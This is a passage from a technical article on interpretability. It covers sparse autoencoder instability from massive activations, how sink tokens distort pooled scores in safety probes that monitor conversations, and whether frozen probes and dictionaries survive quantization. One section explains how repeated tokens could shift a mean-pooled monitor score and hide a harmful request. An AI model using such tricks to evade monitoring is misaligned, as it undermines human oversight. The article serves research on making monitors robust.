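| GPT-2 | 73% | 77.5% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 92% | 90% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 93.5% | 96% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

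Splice cost is the rise in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. In Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 0.115 to 0.065, so the SAE raised perplexity by about 7% instead of 12%.

Both remedies largely repair the ranking, but bypass greatly improves reconstruction only in Qwen2.5 7B. The number of active features aligned with PC1 helps explain why. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs in three models had about 63 such features out of 64 active. On ordinary tokens, GPT-2's SAE had about 3, Pythia-1.4B's about 1 and Qwen's 27.

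Even in Qwen, two-thirds of the improvement came from the 1.9% of tokens with the largest activations. The content error fell by 88% on those tokens and by about 15% on the rest, so someone who examines only ordinary tokens gains much less than the overall improvement.

Bypass stores one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient, so Delisle and Tan also trained versions with one fewer active feature to make the comparison fair. These versions kept 99.4% of the reconstruction gain in Qwen and 68 to 80% in three other models. Whitening cut Qwen's content error by a similar amount but more than doubled its total error.

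### Effects on explanation, probing and steering

Better reconstruction and a more stable ranking don't necessarily make features more useful. Delisle and Tan tested this in three ways.

They had one language model write a one-sentence description of each feature, based on texts where the feature was active. A second model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in other texts. They scored the predictions with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised the score from 0.55 to 0.73 with one pair of models, and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two models swapped roles. Scores also improved for GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and the other Pythia models.

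The score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B and fell slightly in Gemma 2 2B. Some of Llama's original top features may have been easy to describe because they were active almost only at the first token. Bypass barely changed the scores of randomly chosen features in any model, which suggests that it mostly changes which features rank highest.

The second test was sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a small number of SAE features. When the classifier used the 20 features most informative about the label, bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Results on individual tasks ranged from 2.4 points worse to 3.1 points better. Sparse probing selects features by their relation to the label rather than by the importance ranking, so it avoids much of the problem.

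In the steering test, Delisle and Tan tried to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are" after a sentence's subject. They chose five of the top 50 features and replaced their activations with those from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. The edit succeeded if it changed the preferred verb and a similar edit based on a different noun did not.

| Model | Standard top 50 | Post-hoc exclusion | Bypass |
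|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The zeros in the first column suggest that the original ranking selected features with little connection to grammar. Correcting the ranking helped in three of the four affected models, but most edits still failed. Exclusion did about as well as bypass, so there is little reason to retrain an existing SAE just to choose features from it.

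### Which published dictionaries have the problem

Many researchers download SAEs instead of training their own. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for SAEs in several public collections. A ratio near 1 means the reported score is a fair guide to how well the SAE reconstructs the content.

| Collection | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
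| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02 to 1.05 |

The Gemma Scope 2 figure comes only from SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, although the collection covers models with up to 27 billion parameters. One middle-layer SAE left 12% of the total variance and 27% of the content variance unexplained. McDougall and colleagues scale all activations in a layer by one fixed number during training. This scaling cannot close the gap between the two percentages, because it multiplies the error and the variance by the same factor.

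Normalizing each token separately can keep tokens with massive activations from dominating the variance. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs do this by subtracting the average of a token's coordinates and then rescaling its vector to a standard length. For the same dictionary, the ratio was 1.03 in this normalized space and 10.9 when Delisle and Tan measured the error in the original activations. The normalized score is accurate for the SAE's own input, but it doesn't measure how well the SAE reconstructs the residual stream.

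Llama Scope's low ratio seems to come instead from excluding special tokens. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) also used a single scaling factor for each set of activations, but left the beginning-of-text and end-of-text tokens out of training. Delisle and Tan excluded those tokens when they measured the ratio. The massive activations in this model occur mainly at the beginning-of-text token, so leaving it out removes most of the problem.

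*Qwen-Scope* does not give the cutoff the Qwen Team used to discard extremely large activations. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on Qwen3 8B. At the early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens and reduced the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

These SAEs therefore work much better on ordinary tokens than the 98.8 figure suggests, but can fail badly on tokens left out of their training. For one early-layer SAE, the error outside PC1 was 178 times the content variance when the evaluation included every token. With the extreme tokens removed, the SAE missed 25% of the content variance. Anyone using such a dictionary needs to apply a similar filter, because the missing cutoff is part of how the SAE works.

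The length of the evaluation texts also changes the score. For one published Pythia-160M SAE, the total variance unexplained was 2.4% on 128-token texts and 11.9% on 2,049-token texts. The content figure changed much less, from 19.4% to 17.8%. Extreme tokens are rarer in long texts, so PC1 has a smaller share of the variance and hides less of the error. Delisle and Tan used texts of at most 128 tokens for their own SAEs. With 512-token texts, PC1's share in Qwen2.5 7B falls slightly to 99.83%, which would lower the ratio from 890 to about 590.

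### Leaving out the first position

Dropping the first token is a simpler fix than any of these, but it works only in some models. The table gives PC1's share of the variance with and without that token.

| Model and setting | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no beginning-of-sequence token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
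| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The result for Llama depends on whether the input includes the special beginning-of-sequence token. Without it, dropping the first position leaves PC1 with 91% of the variance. A researcher who omits the token could therefore lose the benefit of dropping the first position without noticing. In Gemma 2 2B, excluding all special tokens as well as the first position lowers PC1's share to 15%.

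Where the fix works, it can also correct the feature ranking without retraining. When Delisle and Tan excluded the loss at the first position and recalculated feature importance in GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 70%.

### Instability across the whole dictionary

None of these remedies makes an SAE reproducible as a whole. With bypass, 44 to 68% of all live features recurred in another run, almost the same range as without it. The share rose from 48% to 61% in Qwen2.5 7B but fell slightly in GPT-2.

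Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had already found widespread instability. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features, compared with 42% in Pythia-160M. Across nine training runs, about 35% of the features in an average SAE appeared in no other run.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Delisle and Tan's. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test, requiring a match in both the encoder and the decoder, and their Llama dictionary was about eight times larger. They found that larger dictionaries share fewer features and that longer training increases sharing. Their percentages also come from SAEs on feed-forward layers, while Delisle and Tan used the residual stream. Most feed-forward layers add little to massive activations, so PC1 tiling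 is unlikely to explain most of the instability Paulo and Belrose measured.

Paulo and Belrose found that many features that appear in only one run have clear explanations, so each run misses some interpretable features that another run would find. They suggest treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data where they knew the true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

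A larger study of GPT-2 seems at first to contradict Delisle and Tan. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs and found that most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing a random set of the stable features harmed reconstruction and prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

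Both results can be true because they describe different parts of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues sampled at random from all unstable features, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 features with the largest individual effects. Tiles make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they have little influence on a random sample but can fill the top of a ranking by effect.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy largely the same lower-dimensional region of activation space, but each run divides it into different directions, much as happens with PC1. To build a more stable SAE, they pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE.

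## What do sink tokens do to a monitor that reads a whole conversation?

A probe scores one token at a time, but a monitor has to make one decision about a whole conversation, so it needs a pooling rule to combine the scores into a single number that can be compared with the alarm threshold. Sink tokens can distort that number because many of them have activation vectors tens or hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary tokens. A token with little meaning can then score higher than any of the words that matter.

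### Common pooling rules

Suppose a conversation has n tokens and the probe gives token j the score sⱼ = w·xⱼ. Monitors combine the scores in several ways:

- Last-token pooling uses only the final score, sₙ.
- Mean pooling uses the average, (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n.
- Max pooling uses the largest score, so a few harmful words can raise an alarm in a long text.
- An exponential moving average (EMA) starts at zero and updates at every token: EMAⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)EMAⱼ₋₁. The monitor uses the highest value the average reaches.
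- A rolling mean averages each stretch of, say, 10 consecutive tokens, and the monitor uses the highest of these averages.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average in which token j has a weight proportional to exp(q·xⱼ). Training sets the vector q along with the rest of the probe.

### One sink token

Suppose the first token is a sink with an activation of length 10,000, and w has length 1. If the cosine similarity between them is 0.01, the sink's score is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

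Both numbers are realistic. Kim and colleagues recorded the longest activation vector in each text at every layer of their ungated Qwen model, and the average length was about 11,900. Two random directions in 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so even a probe unrelated to the sink can easily reach 0.01. Sinks are much smaller in some models, such as Pythia-410M, where the same average was 379 and the sink would score less than 4.

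The table shows the pooled score if every other token scores zero.

| Pooling rule | Sink scores 100, 20 tokens | Sink scores 100, 200 tokens | Sink scores −100, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 0.5 | −5.0 |
| Maximum | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 50 | 50 | About 0 |
| Rolling mean, 10 tokens | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Attention | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | −100 to 0 |

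These figures are derived from the formulas. No published study seems to have measured how many false alarms sinks cause in a working monitor.

Under mean pooling, the score depends on the conversation's length. A harmless conversation scores 4.5 points higher at 20 tokens than at 200, and this difference could affect the score more than the content does. Under max pooling, the sink determines the score unless another token scores above 100, so the monitor flags either everything or nothing. A sink with a negative score does no harm here because it is never the maximum.

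In attention pooling, the sink gets nearly all the weight if its q·x is large and positive, and almost none if it is large and negative. The attention probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini first pass each activation through a small MLP. This doesn't limit the sink's influence, because the MLP's formula has no bias terms and doubling its input doubles its output.

The example assumes raw activations. If the monitor first rescales every token's activation vector to the same length, as Reflection AI's does, the sink's length drops to 64 in a model with 4,096 coordinates. Its score is then only 0.64 before any learned gains are applied.

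### When the constant absorbs the shift

The probe's constant b can cancel the sink's effect under mean pooling if the sink and the number of tokens are the same in every conversation. If every conversation has 20 tokens, the sink always adds 5.0, so b = −5.0 removes it.

If lengths vary, b can be right for only one of them. Suppose training sets b to cancel the shift at 100 tokens, where the sink adds 1.0. The remaining error is

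100/n − 1

This is +4.0 at 20 tokens and −0.5 at 200, and it never falls below −1.0 however long the conversation gets. Short conversations therefore have the largest errors. The sink also lets the probe measure length. If the harmful training examples happen to be shorter than the harmless ones, training can align w with the sink, so that the probe uses short length as a sign of harm.

The constant can't help under max pooling. It moves every token's score by the same amount, so the sink still wins.

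A probe trained with one pooling rule can fail when run with another. With mean pooling over 20 tokens, a probe with a sink score of 100 and b = −5 makes the same predictions as one with a sink score of 0 and b = 0. Both fit the training examples equally well, although a penalty on large weights favors the second. Under max pooling, only the second works.

The EMA probe from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic switches rules in this way. It learns its weights from mean activations, then uses the highest EMA value when it runs. But before computing the EMA, it passes each token's score through a sigmoid, so no token can count for more than 1. With α = 0.5, a single sink at the start raises the EMA to at most 0.5, while a sustained harmful passage can still bring it close to 1.

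Several sinks in a row weaken this protection. Wong, Zhang and colleagues found in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) that the first three tokens are all sinks in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They are the beginning-of-sequence token and two tokens from the chat template. If the probe scored all three near 1, the EMA would reach about 0.875 before the user's first word.

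Max pooling can work well when the classifier is trained on the pooled features. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) takes the maximum of each learned feature across tokens and trains a classifier on the result. This detected hallucinations better than mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. By contrast, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied max pooling to directions fitted at the last token, and this did worse than reading only the last token in every case. The paper's explanation is that a direction fitted at one position transfers poorly to others. Neither paper isolates the effect of sinks.

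### Sinks beyond the first token

Skipping the first position may be enough to fix the problem in some models. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found only one sink in Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary prose, always at the start token. Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models produce massive activations only when the text begins with a beginning-of-sequence token.

Other models have sinks elsewhere, as the Qwen2.5 7B results without the first position suggested. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that adding a beginning-of-sequence token to Llama 2 7B's input removes the massive activation from the first word but not from the first period. A monitor that skips only the added token would still read the massive activation at the period.

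Special tokens can also become sinks in the middle of a text. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), the beginning-of-sequence token still attracted heavy attention after it was moved to the 16th position, as did the ordinary token now in first position. Kim and colleagues replaced one token of a text with an end-of-text token at the start or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. In the ungated model, the inserted token was the strongest sink in 88 to 95% of tests. If a monitor reads several documents joined by such tokens, there could therefore be a new sink at every boundary.

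Kim and colleagues also looked for sinks in ordinary text after excluding the first position. They found about 6.7 on average in a Qwen and a Pythia model, and 43 to 45% of these were delimiters such as periods, commas and line breaks. However, they counted any token that received at least half as much attention as the strongest one, up to eight tokens, so tokens could count as sinks even when none of them received much attention.

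Their count also measures attention, while a monitor's score depends on activation size. Adler and colleagues found that boundary tokens received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content tokens, but their median activation size in the massive-activation coordinates was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for content tokens. Some attention sinks would therefore have no unusual effect on a probe.

Wong and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured activation lengths. They ran 30 long solutions to math problems through many models and looked for tokens that turn into sinks partway through the network. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, tokens at positions such as 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked normal until layer 22. A feed-forward layer then made their activations at least ten times longer than average and turned them toward the direction of the first token's activation.

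| Model | Sinks that form in later layers, 30 solutions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 134 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7,662 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33,727 |

Many of these tokens are line breaks, spaces or digits. They stay sinks for 2 to 22 layers, so a monitor's exposure to them depends on which layer it reads. The counts might be quite different for ordinary conversations.

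The later sinks point in nearly the same direction as the first one, so a probe tends to give them scores with the same sign. Under mean pooling, the shift from a single sink shrinks as a text gets longer, but the shift from many sinks may not, because longer texts can contain more of them. The constant b can't cancel this second shift unless the share of sink tokens is the same in every text.

### Repeated words

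Users can also create sinks by repeating a word. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measured the length of activation vectors in an early layer of Llama 2 as the number of repetitions increased. The repeated tokens' activations grew until they were nearly as long as the beginning-of-sequence token's. The same few neurons were responsible for both, since switching them off shrank both.

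The cause is in the first attention layer, which normally distinguishes the first token because that token can attend only to itself. When one word is repeated many times, almost all the attention goes to identical copies, so the layer's output approaches what it would be if the word were at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues got the same effect with groups of similar but not identical tokens.

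The user can therefore control part of a monitor's score. Suppose a 1,000-token conversation contains 100 repeated tokens that each score 100. They raise the mean score by 10, or lower it by 10 if they each score −100. Lowering the mean could hide a harmful request elsewhere in the conversation.

### How existing monitors handle long texts

Kramár and colleagues tested many pooling rules on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on short texts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of harmless code.

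| Probe and pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, EMA | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Trained with attention, run with maximum | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |

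A sink at the first token explains little of this pattern. A score of 100 on that token adds only about 0.0001 to the mean over 900,000 tokens. The mean probe misses long attacks because the harmless code dilutes them. A first-token sink also can't explain why the maximum rules raise so many false alarms on long prompts, because short prompts have one too.

A more likely reason is that each extra token is another chance for the score to cross the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates this effect for repeated attempts at a task. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over 10 attempts and 64% over 20. Sinks that form later in a text could add to the problem, but Kramár and colleagues did not test this.

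Their results also show that a sink does not always set the score under a maximum rule. The linear EMA probe has no sigmoid to limit individual tokens, yet it caught 89% of short attacks and falsely flagged only 1% of ordinary short prompts. It could not have separated attacks from ordinary prompts if the same sink had set the score every time.

For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected the probe that applies attention within 10-token windows and uses the highest result. An ordinary attention probe trained on long texts worked about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks with 1.2% false alarms, but cost 22 times as much to train.

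Mean pooling does better when the evidence is spread through the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations with Llama 3.3 70B. Attention, mean pooling and an average weighted by the probe's own scores worked best, while last-token pooling was consistently poor. Mean pooling worked well even though their probes read activations before normalization, where any sinks have their full size, so sinks do not necessarily ruin a mean probe.

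*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of Anthropic's newer probe over 16 tokens during training, because one token with a "spuriously high activation" could otherwise flag a whole exchange. The training loss also gives the most weight to positions where the probe's harm score is highest, so training would lower any high score that a sink produced in a harmless exchange. When the probe runs, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average. On a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, so a constant sink evidently was not determining its score either.

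None of the developers mentions excluding sink positions in their main accounts of these probes. The 16-token training loss skips the first 15 positions only so that every average covers a full window, and the first average still includes the first token. Averaging over a 16-token window reduces a single sink's score of 100 to 6.25. It gives much less protection against a run of repeated words, which can fill the whole window with sinks.

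## Do probes and SAE features survive when the deployed model is quantized?

Researchers usually train probes and SAEs on a model's 16-bit version, but many people run a quantized copy. Retraining for each copy takes labelled examples for a probe and a lot of computation for an SAE, so developers would rather keep the originals. A probe that is kept unchanged when the model changes is called a frozen probe.

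Quantization adds some error e to each activation x, so a frozen probe computes

w·(x + e) + b = (w·x + b) + w·e

The damage depends on the size of w·e relative to the difference in score between the two classes. In published tests, the usual quantization methods have rarely ruined a frozen probe. SAE features change more, although the main evidence comes from a cruder rounding method.

### Frozen monitors

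*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tests four monitors on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. They look for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe prompts among harmless ones that resemble them. Each monitor is a linear probe that reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers. Duan trained five probes for every combination of model, monitor and layer, then updated the models in up to twelve ways and ran the same probes again. Three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 combinations of probe and update, or cells.

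Five of the updates are quantization methods. The other seven use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Merged LoRA merges these matrices into the weights after training, and QLoRA trains them on top of a 4-bit model.

The main measure is AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a final AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

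| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant-style, 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

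Across all the quantized models, 1.9% of cells had a large drop and none failed. The contrast with fine-tuning held when Duan varied the cutoff for a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07. Large drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for LoRA.

The 840 quantization cells are narrower evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only seven quantized models, two based on Gemma and five on Qwen, and cells from the same model are not independent. Seven models are enough to show that quantization often leaves probes usable, but not to estimate how often it makes them unusable in general.

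Duan argues that the contrast arises because quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. The information usually survives fine-tuning but moves to a different direction. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan's explanation also fits the QLoRA result, since the 4-bit base model did little harm by itself.

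### Repairing a frozen probe without labels

If the information has only moved, a developer can try to move it back. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models, which gives pairs of activations x and x′, and fitted a matrix A so that Ax′ is close to x. The old probe then reads Ax′. This need not add any cost once the monitor is running, because

w·(Ax′) = (Aᵀw)·x′

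so the developer can compute the new weights Aᵀw once and apply them directly to the updated model.

Duan tested this on 216 cells from fine-tuned models. 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. The personal-information monitors returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, against 0.855 on the original model. Shuffling the pairs made the probes much worse, so realignment needs matching prompts.

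The repair tests did not cover quantization, which left little to repair. The method also needs the original model, and a close fit between activations does not guarantee a good probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that better alignment did not mean better transfer when probes were moved between different models. A developer would still need some labelled examples to confirm that a repair had worked.

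### Small losses in AUC can hide larger ones

AUC averages over all alarm thresholds, but a monitor runs at one threshold, usually chosen to give very few false alarms. Duan therefore also measured recall, the share of positive examples caught, with the false alarm rate held at 1%.

| Monitor | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
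| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Unsafe prompts | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

These figures combine all twelve updates, and two-thirds of the cells come from fine-tuning. The study does not report recall separately for quantization, but a simple model shows how a small change in AUC can accompany a much larger loss of recall.

Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve in each class, with the same standard deviation and with averages d standard deviations apart. Then

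AUC = Φ(d/√2) and recall at 1% false alarms = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. If quantization adds independent noise, the new scores have some correlation c with the old ones within each class, and the separation shrinks from d to cd. The table starts from d = 3.

| Correlation with old scores | Separation | AUC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
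| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.972 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.931 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.856 | 20% |

A correlation of 0.9 lowers the AUC by only 0.011 but recall by about 10 points, much as with the high-stakes monitor. For this probe, the median AUC losses from quantization (0.002 to 0.006) would correspond to recall losses of about 2 to 6 points. The table also assumes that the developer resets the threshold. With the old threshold, noise at a correlation of 0.9 would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 1.8%.

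In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) found that average accuracy also hides changes in individual decisions. Khatri kept the weights of three models fixed and changed only the number format used to run them and the batch size (the number of texts processed together), both of which slightly alter rounding. The change in accuracy understated the number of changed decisions by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

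Even so, only 0.076% of the probe's decisions changed when it read the last token of the prompt. When it read text as the model generated it, 2.8% changed, mostly because the model had written something different. The rate was at most 0.15% where the two runs had produced the same tokens and 12.9% where the texts had diverged. In bfloat16, changing the batch size alone led to a different token at position 20 in a quarter of the texts.

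Quantization also changes the weights, so a quantized model may write different replies from the original model. Duan's main results use fixed prompts, so they don't measure this effect. A monitor that runs on the model's replies could flag different conversations even if its probe still works perfectly.

### Cruder rounding at four bits

*ProbeX*, an open-source project that runs frozen probes on live model servers, helps separate the effect of the number of bits from that of the rounding method. It tests versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 7B. Probes kept their performance under an 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) and under 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ, but plain 4-bit rounding to the nearest level lowered the AUC of a personal-information probe by 0.23 at layer 20.

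GPTQ and AWQ use the same number of bits but are designed to limit the effect of rounding. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors. AWQ uses typical activations to find the weights that matter most and scales them so that they lose less precision. Knowing that a model is "4-bit" is therefore not enough to predict whether a probe will still work.

*ProbeX* also describes a check for such failures. The check recomputes a difference-of-means direction on the quantized model and measures its cosine similarity to the frozen probe, relative to the same similarity for the 16-bit model. Across 53 cells, this relative similarity fell to about zero in the broken cases and separated them perfectly from the rest. The check requires no labels from live traffic, but the idea for it came from the same 53 cells, so it still needs to be tested on new models.

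### Frozen dictionaries

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether individual SAE features survive quantization, using published SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and a late layer of Pythia-70M. Duan quantized the models' weights to between 8 and 4 bits by plain rounding, with a separate step size for each output of a matrix, and kept the SAEs at full precision.

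Duan compared each feature's activations in the original and quantized models on the same tokens, 200,000 for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. Duan counted only features active on more than one token in 1,000.

| Bits | Pythia-70M features surviving | Pythia-70M perplexity | Gemma 2 2B features surviving | Gemma 2 2B perplexity |
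|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, nearly all the features that did not survive were degraded, and at most 1% were damaged. The survival rate depends heavily on the cutoff. In Pythia at 6 bits, it falls from 80% to 44% when the cutoff rises from 0.8 to 0.95.

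The layer mattered even more. At layer 2 of Pythia-70M, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. Layer 4 accumulates rounding errors from more layers, but the two layers also have different SAEs, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### When perplexity improves

At 7 bits, 18.7% of Gemma's features degraded, yet its perplexity fell by 5.6%, which normally indicates a better model. Someone who checked only perplexity would have missed the degradation. The drop in perplexity appeared again in five random samples of the text.

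But Gemma predicted the text poorly even before rounding. Its perplexity was 459 when Duan cut the text into short blocks and 46 with longer, overlapping windows. This is possibly because blocks cut from a longer text lack the beginning-of-sequence token, which Gemma 2 needs to form its usual massive activations. If so, the Gemma figures would come from a model in an unusual state. A small gain from such a poor baseline is weak evidence that 7-bit rounding leaves Gemma's predictions unharmed in normal use.

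*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) provides separate evidence that perplexity is a rough guide to the damage quantization causes. It tested how well quantized models could define 429 rare words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, two models had similar increases in perplexity, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of its correct definitions and the second lost 43.6%. The study measured answers rather than activations, so it supports the general point about perplexity but does not confirm the figures for SAE features.

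### Which features survive

Duan used features' behaviour in the original model to predict which ones would survive 6-bit rounding, with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. The best single predictor was a feature's highest activation. In Gemma, 92% of the features in the top quarter by this measure survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

A rough calculation shows why strength matters. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature's activation, the correlation between its old and new values is

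c = 1 / √(1 + (noise SD / signal SD)²)

where SD is the standard deviation across tokens. For c to exceed 0.9, the noise SD must be less than about 48% of the signal SD. If every feature had the same amount of noise, the weak ones would fail first. Real features are less tidy, partly because Gemma's SAE sets an activation to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a little noise can switch a weak feature on or off.

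Sink tokens could make this measure misleading. Suppose a feature has an activation of 100 at one sink token in every 256 and about 1 elsewhere. The sink alone gives it a standard deviation of about 6.2. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 would obscure its ordinary activations but leave the correlation at about 0.9. The feature would be on the borderline of survival because of a token that carries little information about the text. Duan does not report results with sink tokens removed, so it is unclear how many features survive only because of them.

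### Why probes seem to do better than features

The two studies agree at 8 bits, where frozen probes barely changed and about 99% of SAE features survived. They disagree at lower precision, where their rounding methods differ. The monitor study used methods designed to limit the damage, while the SAE study used plain rounding, which at 4 bits raised perplexity by 46% in Gemma and 371% in Pythia. Few developers would deploy a model with such losses. SAE features may survive GPTQ or AWQ much better, but Duan did not test those methods.

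The measures also have different tolerances, so the same amount of noise can make a feature count as degraded but barely lower a probe's AUC. In the probe example above, the AUC falls by only 0.011 when the new scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the old ones. The correlation must fall to about 0.7 before the AUC drops by 0.05, the monitor study's cutoff for a large drop.

Probes also benefit from adding up many coordinates. Suppose the two classes differ by δ in each of Gemma's 2,304 coordinates, and rounding adds an independent error of size ε to each. If the probe's weight vector w has length 1 and entries of equal size, its score differs between the classes by δ√2,304, or 48δ, while the error in the score is about ε. Even if ε is five times δ, the difference in score is nearly ten times the error. Errors that point in the same direction as w add up instead of cancelling.

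An SAE feature is also a weighted sum over all the coordinates, so summing alone cannot explain the gap. A more important reason may be that a probe's builder chooses a direction that clearly separates two classes, while a dictionary contains thousands of features, many of them weak. A single strong SAE feature used as a monitor might survive quantization as well as a probe does, but neither study compares the two.

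### Other evidence

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that an SAE trained on the original model also worked on a compressed one, though slightly worse than a newly trained SAE. They pruned GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B by setting half of their weights to zero, and did not test quantization.

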